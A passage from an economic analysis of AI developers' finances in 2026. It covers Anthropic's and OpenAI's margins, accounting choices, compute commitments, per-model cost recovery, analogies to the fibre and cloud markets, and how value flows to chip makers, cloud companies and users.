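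Anthropic had an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue in the same three months. According to Sacra, usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Customers who are charged by use pay more when they cost more to serve. OpenAI has a much larger free service than Anthropic and spends more on computing that does not yet bring in revenue.

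### What makes the figures hard to compare

The companies also record the same kinds of transactions differently, such as sales through cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs $30. The developer can record the sale in two ways.

| | Full price as revenue (gross) | Only its own share as revenue (net) |
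|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $20 | – |
| Cost of computing | $30 | $30 |
| Left for the developer | $50 | $50 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 62.5% |
| Revenue per compute dollar | 3.33 | 2.67 |

The developer earns the same $50 either way, but recording the full price makes the company look larger, its computing look more productive, and its gross margin look worse.

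Anthropic counts the full price of cloud marketplace sales as revenue, and these sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica. Assuming the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales, excluding their share would have cut Anthropic's first-half revenue from $16.3 billion to $14.7 billion and its revenue per dollar spent on compute from $1.82 to $1.65. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each partner, so outsiders cannot calculate the correction accurately.

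OpenAI's revenue figures include only its own share of sales made through partners. Counting those sales in full would have raised its annualised revenue in the autumn by about 40%. The same increase would bring third-quarter revenue to $14 billion and reduce the adjusted loss from 109% of revenue to 78%. The loss would still be $10.9 billion, so the accounting difference does not explain the gap between the two companies.

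Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year, close to its annualised figure of $47 billion in May. In June, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) had warned investors to rely on net revenue and expected revenue in the official accounts to be well below the annualised figures Anthropic had published.

Discounts on computing capacity can shift profit from one quarter to another. SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June 2026 while it was moving onto SpaceX's Colossus machines, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month, or $2.5 billion for the two months, so a discount of more than 39% would have been worth more than Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. But Anthropic was not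 yet using all of the capacity, which may explain some of the discount.

Leases will make Anthropic's future margins hard to compare with past ones. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules treat such a lease much like buying the equipment with a loan.

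For example, suppose a developer pays $24 million a year for compute for five years. Under a service contract, it records an operating cost of $24 million each year. Under a lease with an interest rate of 8%, it records equipment worth about $96 million and spreads that over five years, for an operating cost of $19.2 million a year. The interest, about $7.7 million in the first year, is deducted after operating profit. The developer pays the same amount either way, but under the lease its operating profit is $4.8 million a year higher and its revenue per compute dollar on that equipment is 25% higher. Its operating cash flow is about $16 million higher in the first year, because it records repayments of the lease principal as financing.

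An investor checking whether Anthropic's computing became more productive in 2027 will therefore have to add back the interest and lease repayments. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, quoted by MarketWatch, expects the move to direct control of computing to test whether Anthropic can keep using capital as efficiently as it has so far.

The table gathers the figures with the costs that each one subtracts.

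| Developer and period | Measure | Result | Costs subtracted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January–July 2026 | API margin | 82.9% | Serving API customers | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek, January–July 2026 | Gross margin | 44.6% | Serving all users, probably including free ones | Press reports |
| Anthropic, reported September 2026 | Margin without training | 80% | Probably the cost of serving customers | Dina |
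| Anthropic, Q2 2026 forecast | Estimated gross margin | 44% | Apparently all computing | PitchBook |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Revenue left after computing | 52% | All computing, including training | Parekh |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Revenue left after computing | 42% | All computing, including training | Eastmoney |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating margin | 15% | All operating costs except pay in shares and donations | Nolan |
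| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Operating margin | −3% | All operating costs | Sacra |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | Gross margin | 39% | Serving users | Press reports |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Adjusted operating margin | about −109% | Operating costs, with the company's own exclusions | The Next Web |

### How close prices are to cost

The API margins are strong evidence that prices in 2026 were well above the cost of serving customers. DeepSeek gives its models away for any host to sell, and its API customers still paid 5.8 times what it cost to serve them. Part of that markup was a return on scarce chips. Anthropic's 80% margin implies that its prices were five times the cost of serving customers, for models that no other company can offer on its own terms.

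Developers have much less room to cut prices if they must cover their total costs, not only the cost of serving. With use and costs unchanged, Anthropic could have cut its third-quarter prices by about 15% before its adjusted profit disappeared, and by about 80% before it lost money on each sale. A price war could therefore leave a developer unable to pay for training while its prices were far above the cost of serving.

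The average price that US businesses paid Anthropic per token fell 22% between 1 August and September, by Ramp's measure. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell by less than five percentage points over the whole quarter. Lower costs per token must have offset much of the price decline, either because customers moved to models that are cheaper to run or because they reused more cached text. This matches the earlier example of a price cut that passes on a saving.

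Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar fell in the third quarter mainly because computing became more expensive. People who argue that AI will become nearly free expect the opposite, with computing becoming cheap and AI prices falling too. Scarce chips can reduce a developer's margin, as a price war can, but they also help keep prices from falling.

Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity in its own data centres as they open. Revenue per compute dollar should then recover, unless price cuts or higher training spending offset the saving. The fourth quarter of 2026 will be the first full quarter with Opus 5.5's lower prices, so its results will give a better measure of how much price competition costs Anthropic.

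## Whether the income can pay for new models and long contracts

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its spending on computing in the previous six months. OpenAI recovered less than half of GPT-5's development cost while GPT-5 was its main model in 2025. Customers move to newer models within months, so developers have little time to recover the cost of each model. Anthropic has promised to pay about $901 billion through 2045, mostly for computing, although most of its customers can leave at short notice.

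### The account of a single model

Let T be the cost of training a model, including the research behind it. The developer recovers T if

monthly revenue × gross margin × months on sale ≥ T

Suppose T is $5 billion and the model brings in $9 billion over six months. At a gross margin of 60%, the developer spends $3.6 billion on serving customers and has $5.4 billion left, which is $0.4 billion more than T. If a competitor forces it to halve its price and customers respond by using twice as many tokens, revenue is still $9 billion, but the cost of serving doubles to $7.2 billion and only $1.8 billion is left. At that rate, the developer would need almost 17 months of sales to recover T.

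A developer with a higher starting margin can survive the same price cut. At a starting margin of 85%, serving costs rise from $1.35 billion to $2.7 billion, and the remaining $6.3 billion still covers T.

The example assumes steady revenue, but a model's revenue usually shrinks as better ones appear. If its share of the market's revenue shrinks steadily by 96% a year, as Zhang and colleagues found was typical, and the market stays the same size, the model earns about 4.25 times its first month's revenue over its lifetime. With $1.5 billion in the first month and a 60% margin, lifetime gross profit is $3.8 billion, which is less than T, so the model loses money. If the market grows by 10% a month, lifetime gross profit is $5.7 billion, which is enough to cover T.

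### How long a model sells

AI models sell for only a short time, which fits Lorica's finding that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Much of the revenue that an old Claude model loses goes to a newer Claude model. Opus 5 was Anthropic's newest Opus for 60 days before Opus 5.5 replaced it, and customers who switched were still paying Anthropic. A developer loses the income for good only when customers go to a competitor. A new release can also reuse much of the research behind the last one. It therefore makes more sense to compare income with costs for a family of models than for a single release.

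### Whether GPT-5 recovered its cost

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, applied this kind of account to OpenAI. They work at Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Because OpenAI does not publish accounts for each model, they counted everything it sold between the releases of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Their figures, which they revised in March 2026, are based on press reports and statements by OpenAI.

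| August to December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Computing to serve paying and free users | 4 |
| Gross profit | about 2 |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | about 5 |

OpenAI therefore recovered about 40% of the cost. To recover all of it in four months, it would have needed a gross margin of about 83%, but Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the actual margin was about 30%. Excluding research, OpenAI roughly broke even after paying for staff, marketing and offices.

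The result depends on which costs belong to GPT-5. Serving free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending. Without that spending, gross profit would have been $3.6 billion to $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion in research costs. The choice of research costs matters more. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. This leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on but includes experiments that helped later models. If only $2 billion of the $5 billion belonged to GPT-5, the model broke even.

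Sevilla and colleagues do not think the loss is necessarily alarming, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors for the next one. But they note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months, which left OpenAI little time to profit from its lead.

### Anthropic's result in 2026

Anthropic did much better in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. That leaves about $13.9 billion, or 85% of revenue, after serving costs.

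Anthropic spent about $5.1 billion on all its computing in the previous six months. Even if all of that went to developing models, gross profit in the following six months was about 2.7 times as much. Including research staff's pay would lower the ratio.

Anthropic's gross profit of $13.9 billion also covered the research it was doing at the time. Kahn puts computing for research and development at $9.7 billion, but that figure probably includes staff, because Anthropic's whole computing bill for the half-year was about $8.9 billion.

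Anthropic's rapid growth explains much of the difference from GPT-5, since its revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier. Its customers also mostly pay by use, whereas OpenAI serves a very large number of users for free. OpenAI was still unprofitable in the third quarter of 2026, when its loss was larger than its revenue.

### Amodei's argument that each model is profitable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* reports the example he gave John Collison. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023. In 2024 it earns $200 million from that model and spends $1 billion training another. The first model has earned twice its cost, but the company loses $800 million in 2024.

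The table extends the example at the same ratios to 2025, then assumes that the company stops increasing its training budget in 2026.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

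The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, each model would only just recover its training cost, and the company would make no profit in 2026.

If r is the gross profit a model earns for each dollar of its development cost, and g is the factor by which development costs grow from one model to the next, then

company's result = cost of the last model × (r − g)

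before other expenses. In the table, r is 2 and g is 10 until the last year, when g falls to 1. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, r was at most about 2.7. Its computing costs rose about 1.8-fold from the previous half-year, which gives a rough value for g. GPT-5's r was about 0.4, so OpenAI would have lost money even if its next model had cost nothing extra.

Critics reply that a developer cannot just stop increasing its spending. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* argues that open-weight models would then catch up and offer the same ability much more cheaply. Lorica similarly argues that Anthropic could improve its margins for a while by cutting research, but that this might give competitors an opening. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic itself claims that its rivals will beat it unless its models learn to improve AI systems on their own.

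Amodei's argument therefore depends on how r changes when g falls. If every leading developer runs short of chips or money at once, they may all slow down and keep their customers. Developers of open-weight models could still catch up, because copying an existing ability costs less than discovering it. They were three to ten months behind in 2026, depending on the test, so a leader that stopped improving could have less than a year of high prices left.

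### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A developer can postpone its next training run but not payments it has already promised. Anthropic buys much of its computing through take-or-pay contracts, which oblige it to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Suppliers want such promises before they build, since a landlord can borrow against the lease to pay for construction (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

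Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $518 billion to $901 billion within seven weeks. The lowest figure appeared in September, a month before the public filing, in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) and Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and other reports then added up different parts of the October prospectus, which left the overall total blank. Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November and raised it on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

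| Total | Published | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Computing, before the public filing | PYMNTS, Almazora |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $630 billion | 27 October | Seven large contracts for cloud capacity and equipment | Tully |
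| About $800 billion | 27–28 October | Computing deals taken together | Lorica, Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed so far | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The $900.9 billion figure is the best because it is the newest and most complete. The figures differ mostly because of what each writer included. Kahn's $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which equals the sum of those companies' contracts in the October filing. The rest is for smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda.

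Global Data Center Hub counts $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of June, plus about $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic added later. These total $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total in October was probably lower. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date total only about $105 billion, so the $417 billion must include contracts from 2026.

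Even the newest total may be too low. Anthropic expects to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's chips from 2028 to 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of obligations. Including it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

### How firm the contracts are

Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion in the seven large contracts, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable. That share depends partly on the SpaceX contracts, which are worth up to $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that either side can end the original SpaceX agreement, which costs $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice. If all the SpaceX contracts could be cancelled this way, and no others could be cancelled, 81% of the total would be non-cancellable.

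*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay the difference. It owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, but can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Weak demand does not reduce what it owes Microsoft.

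The longest contracts are for power and buildings. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no limit on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom last only five years, so the company will still be paying for some sites after replacing their chips several times.

### How much revenue the contracts require

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the total in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter spending on computing was equivalent to $39 billion a year, so the contracts alone will raise its computing bill by about 80%. It expects $451.6 billion, including the first year's payments, to fall due by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. The remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045, or about $30 billion a year.

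Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customer contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than two months of third-quarter sales and 1.2% of its own commitments. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to companies that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

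Anthropic has large cash reserves. According to Sean, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, for a total of about $213 billion. The table estimates how long this money would last at different levels of revenue, assuming that costs other than computing stay at the third-quarter rate of $18.5 billion a year and that Anthropic cancels no contracts and buys no extra capacity.

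| Revenue per year | Left for computing | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall from October 2027 | Cash lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter rate) | $15 billion | $55 billion | $102 billion | Spring 2029 |
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | $49 billion | $21 billion | $68 billion | Mid-2030 |
| $136 billion (double) | $117 billion | None | About zero | Beyond 2030 |

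Anthropic therefore needs to roughly double its revenue by late 2027 to pay for its contracts without using its savings. If its other costs grew in line with revenue, it would need about 2.4 times as much revenue. At the third quarter's growth rate, its revenue would double in less than six months, but that rate was already far below the second quarter's.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects.

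Commitments have so far grown no faster than revenue. They rose about 8.6-fold, from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $901 billion in November 2026, while annualised revenue rose about ninefold, from $9 billion to Sacra's estimate of $80 billion at the end of October. But revenue can fall within a month, faster than most of the commitments can be reduced.

### What would happen if revenue fell short

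Suppose cheap models became good enough for most work, and a large developer's revenue stopped growing while its computing contracts expanded. It would still owe the full amount under those contracts, so it would have to cover any lost revenue from profit or savings.

The developer would first have spare chips. It would gain from selling the spare capacity at any price above short-run marginal cost, which is close to zero when the rent includes electricity. But a low price is only attractive if existing customers don't get it. Suppose the developer uses 60% of its capacity and has revenue of $40 billion a year. Selling the other 40% at a tenth of the usual price would add $2.7 billion. If every customer got the low price, total revenue would fall to $6.7 billion.

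The developer would therefore try to limit its discounts to quiet hours, slow service or small models. This would stop working once a competitor with the same problem cut its main prices. The price war would then spread to developers that had planned their capacity well, because their customers could switch too.

Training and research probably made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, and a developer with fewer customers could use some of its idle chips to train its next model. It would run short of money later, when it needed to order newer chips or keep its researchers. If it delayed a model for lack of money, it would lose more customers and have even less to spend on the next one.

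Suppliers would share the losses. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Landlords and power companies have also built for Anthropic, relying on its promises. They would probably rather accept lower payments than take back specialised buildings when many others are empty.

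Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and they also supply it, buy from it and compete with it, according to Forlini. Any of them could ease the terms of its contracts with Anthropic in exchange for more shares or control. Google can also pay for its own AI models with advertising revenue, so it could sell at a loss for longer than a company that depends on AI revenue. A long price war would therefore tend to concentrate AI development in a few large technology companies.

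Governments could also rescue a developer they considered important to national security. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled this out in November 2025, writing that "there will be no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the United States had at least five leading developers and that if one failed, others would replace it.

### Long-distance fibre after 2000

American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, found that it was doubling about once a year. In 2001 and 2002, the Wall Street Journal published estimates that less than 3% of installed fibre was in use.

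William Norton, who tracked what networks paid to have their internet traffic carried, found that the monthly price per megabit per second fell from $675 in 2000 to $120 in 2003. If traffic doubled every year, it grew eightfold while the price fell to about a sixth, so revenue from carrying it would have risen by roughly 40%. These approximate figures suggest that sellers can be unable to pay for what they have built even when growing use makes up for lower prices.

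Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed in July, though accounting fraud contributed to its collapse. The cables stayed in use, and their new owners could charge low prices because they had paid little for them.

### Cloud computing

In March 2014, Google cut the price of its cloud storage by about 68% and of its rented computers by 32%. Amazon responded the next day by cutting its main storage price by 51% on average. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $245 million on about $1.05 billion of revenue in the first quarter. In the second, it made $77 million on about $1 billion, so its margin fell from 23% to 8%.

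The margin of Amazon's cloud division recovered to 25% in 2016 and reached 37% in 2024, when the division made $39.8 billion on revenue of $107.6 billion, according to Amazon's annual reports. Its costs fell along with its prices, and few competitors could afford to build at the same scale. Customers had also built their software around Amazon's services, which made leaving expensive.

Cloud companies also have long contracts with their customers. According to Sean, Amazon reported about $578 billion of signed future cloud business in September 2026. Anthropic's minimum payments make up 19% of that, so the security of that business depends partly on whether Anthropic's less committed customers keep buying.

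### Which conditions match AI

| Condition | Fibre around 2001 | Cloud computing | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity compared with demand | Under 3% of fibre in use | Sellers expanded as demand grew | Chips scarce |
| Forecasts of demand | Far too high | Close enough to keep margins up | Too low at Anthropic so far |
| Cost of switching seller | Low | High | Low for software, higher for testing |
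| Customers' commitments | Could not cover the carriers' debts | $578 billion at Amazon alone | $10.8 billion at Anthropic |
| Money for building | Mostly debt | Mostly profits from other businesses | Share sales, leases and suppliers' credit |

AI looks more like cloud computing in that capacity is scarce and a few sellers lead the market, but more like fibre in its easy switching and reliance on forecasts. The scarcity is the strongest evidence against a near-term collapse like fibre's. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity and that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

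A shortage can end without anyone building too much. After fibre-optic cables were laid, engineers learned to send many more signals through each strand, which added to the surplus. Better software likewise increases the output of each chip, as SemiAnalysis' autumn comparison showed. If demand for tokens grows more slowly than output per chip, Anthropic will need fewer chips than it has agreed to pay for.

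A surplus of AI chips should also not last as long as the fibre glut did, because cable lasts for decades and chips for about five years. Owners of surplus chips can wait for them to wear out and order fewer replacements. Anthropic could let its five-year chip leases expire, but it would still owe money on its 20-year contracts for power and buildings.

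## Who gains if models themselves earn little, and how developers respond

In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's quarterly operating profit was almost three times the combined quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon and Google earned fees and rent from Anthropic and held shares in it worth about $300 billion. Developers are trying to keep more of the money by selling finished products, carrying advertising, designing chips and speeding up their research, but rivals can copy most of these responses.

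### Why money moves to the scarce part

A customer pays for a result, such as a repaired program. Producing it takes chips, a cloud company to run them, a model, and an application that connects the model to the customer's files. Suppose the result is worth $10 to the customer and costs the four sellers $2 in total. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge up to $8 above cost. If rivals match the model, the developer loses that $8, and the seller of another scarce part can charge more instead. For example, a single maker of suitable chips could raise its price by up to $8. If no part is scarce, the price falls to $2 and the customer gains the $8 difference.

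Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor described this pattern in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), and the personal computer is a standard example. Many companies could assemble the machines, but nearly all of those companies needed Microsoft's operating system. In 1999 Compaq, a leading PC maker, kept about 1.5% of its revenue as net profit, while Microsoft kept about 39%.

### Chip makers

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the three months to 25 October 2026, so equipment that sells for $100 costs the company about $25 to make. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue.

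| Company and quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | +77.5 | 67% |
| Anthropic, to 30 September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| OpenAI, to 30 September 2026 | 10 | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% |

Nvidia can charge this much while chips are scarce. At a gross margin of 50%, equipment that now sells for $100 would sell for about $50, and computing would be cheaper for every developer. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects its margin to slip to 71–72% next quarter and its revenue to reach about $130 billion, partly because that quarter is a week longer. Its gross profit would therefore still rise, from about $87 billion to $93 billion.

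Nvidia's own supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about ten months of revenue at the current rate. If demand for chips dropped, Nvidia would have the same problem as a developer with take-or-pay contracts.

### Cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their customers and each keep a fee. Sales through the three companies grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 44% for the first nine months of 2026. The two figures imply about 40% for the third quarter, so Anthropic's direct sales were growing faster than sales through the three companies by then.

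The size of the fee is uncertain. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays Reuters' calculation that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. Lichtenberg reports that the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Sales through the cloud companies were about $7.8 billion in that period, so the fees would be at least 34 cents per dollar. Either the cloud companies' cut roughly doubled or the $2.7 billion includes other payments to partners. If the figure is right, Anthropic paid more to have Claude distributed than the $2.4 billion it spent serving tokens to all its customers.

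Amazon and Google also rent computing to Anthropic and own part of the company. At the November share price of $83, Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% stake about $147 billion. The two companies had invested about $51 billion.

Low model prices would reduce the fee, which is a percentage of sales, and the value of the shares. But the rent would continue into the 2030s for as long as Anthropic could pay it. The cloud companies also pay much of their income to chip makers. The largest of them bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in a single quarter.

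### Makers of applications

Suppose a company that builds applications on AI models charges $50 to review a contract and spends $10 of that on tokens. If token prices fall by 90%, it saves $9 per review, but it keeps that saving only until a rival paying the same lower price charges $41. To keep it longer, the company needs something the rival lacks, such as years of the customer's own contracts.

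Application makers can also lose money when their customers use more tokens. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, used to include 500 requests a month in its $20 plan. Agents made some requests far more expensive than others, and in June 2025 Cursor replaced the allowance with $20 of use at the model developers' API prices. After customers complained, Cursor apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges.

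### Users

Users gain both from paying less for what they already did and from doing things that used to cost too much. The company from the earlier example has 100 tasks a day worth at least $10 each and another 400 worth between $1 and $10. When the price of a task falls from $10 to $1, the company saves $900 a day on the first 100. If the other 400 are worth $4 each on average, it gains another $1,200 by doing them. The developer's revenue from this company falls from $1,000 to $500 a day, while the company is $2,100 a day better off.

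The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this gain by asking Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated in 2025 that the benefit beyond what people paid was about $97 billion in 2024, when the leading sellers earned about $7 billion from these products in the United States. Answers to such questions are imprecise, but the benefit would exceed the revenue even if the estimate were far off.

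Lorica makes a similar distinction about Anthropic's prospectus, which cites the more than $40 trillion of value that knowledge workers generate each year. At an annual rate, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 0.17% of that sum.

### Selling finished products instead of tokens

Coding agents are harder to compare on price than tokens. An agent includes software that finds the right files, runs tests and asks for permission. A team that has built its habits around one also has more to lose by switching. Lorica finds that Anthropic's customers are moving beyond the API to Claude Code and to Cowork, its agent for other office work.

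Anthropic's accounts do not show whether these products earn a higher margin. Most of its revenue comes from usage-based charges, which can cover both plain API access and finished products, such as agents, that bill by the token.

Rivals can copy a developer's product, and customers can run a different model in it. DeepSeek already offers a one-click set-up that runs its own model in OpenAI's Codex, so OpenAI could keep the user but lose the token sales. Customers can also send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. A company that tried Amazon's Ergo first on every task would need Opus 5.5 for only the 35% that failed, so Anthropic would lose about two-thirds of its revenue from that work.

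### Charging for each completed task

A developer that charges per task keeps the saving when tokens become cheaper, at least until a rival cuts its own price per task. It also bears the cost of failed attempts. Suppose it charges $2 for a completed task and each attempt costs it 40 cents to serve. If 80% of attempts succeed, a completed task costs 50 cents on average and the developer keeps $1.50. If only 15% succeed, a completed task costs about $2.67 and the developer loses about 67 cents.

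Darth Sahara (2026), in *Зафиксирован слом модели ценообразования на рынке КНР*, reports that Bank of America's analysts see Chinese providers moving from flat cuts in token prices to tiered prices, with the cost of a whole task as the main measure. The analysts say basic inference is quickly becoming a commodity, while models with strong reasoning, long inputs or agent abilities still sell at higher prices. Darth Sahara describes this as a shift to paying for finished tasks but names no provider that bills that way. Tencent advertises a cost of 0.038 yuan per task, but that does not mean it charges only for tasks that succeed.

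Billing by result exists where success is easy to recognise. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each question its AI agent resolves. Writing software or analysing a contract is harder to bill this way because buyer and seller can disagree about whether the work is finished. OpenAI's customers rejected the idea because they could not see how the price would be set. For simple, standard tasks, buyers can also compare prices per task as easily as prices per token.

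### Subscriptions

A flat subscription fee does not fall automatically when tokens become cheaper. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 to serve, the developer keeps 60% of the fee, and 80% if the cost of serving then halves. The higher margin lasts only while subscribers cannot get an equally good service for less, and many can already get one for free.

Flat fees also attract heavy users. A subscriber who runs agents all day can cost more than $20 to serve, so developers set limits or charge extra for use. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) covers OpenAI's ad revenue. On the same day, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was offering California's state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage. For these customers, OpenAI has given up the per-user fee, which token prices do not affect.

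### Advertising

Advertisers pay for people's attention, so the price of an advertisement does not depend on the cost of a token. Cheaper inference therefore raises the profit on each free user. OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that annualised revenue from advertising in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion less than 200 days after the advertising launched. According to EconoTimes, Friar put the figure at $2 billion before the November holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

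At $3 billion, advertising would be about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue and about $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Sevilla and colleagues' estimates for late 2025 imply that OpenAI was spending about $5 billion to $6 billion a year to serve free users. Advertising at the December rate would cover 50% to 60% of that, although the number of users and the cost of serving them have changed since.

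The holiday rate may not last. Several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies said on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI also competes for advertisers with Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic sells no advertising and gives no sign in its prospectus of planning to.

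### Owning chips and data centres

Owning hardware can lower a developer's costs, though it does not let the developer charge more. Nvidia equipment that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If a developer designed a chip that also cost $25 to make, and its manufacturing partner took a 50% margin, the developer would pay $50. Its rivals would still pay $100, so it could match their prices and keep the difference.

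The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. In early tests, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip produced almost as many output tokens per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin, a good result for a first chip but not a cost lead. Friar wrote in OpenAI's July post that the company did not have to own every asset and could "own, partner, or buy". Anthropic has a clearer reason to control more capacity, since it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter.

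Financing can use up part of the saving. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's notes cover the rent on Anthropic's chips and that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. If the full $42 billion stayed unpaid for five years at 9%, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. A developer with its own hardware also bears the cost of idle chips. If all the leading developers design their own chips, competition will lead them to pass the savings on to customers.

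### Keeping the strongest models for selected customers

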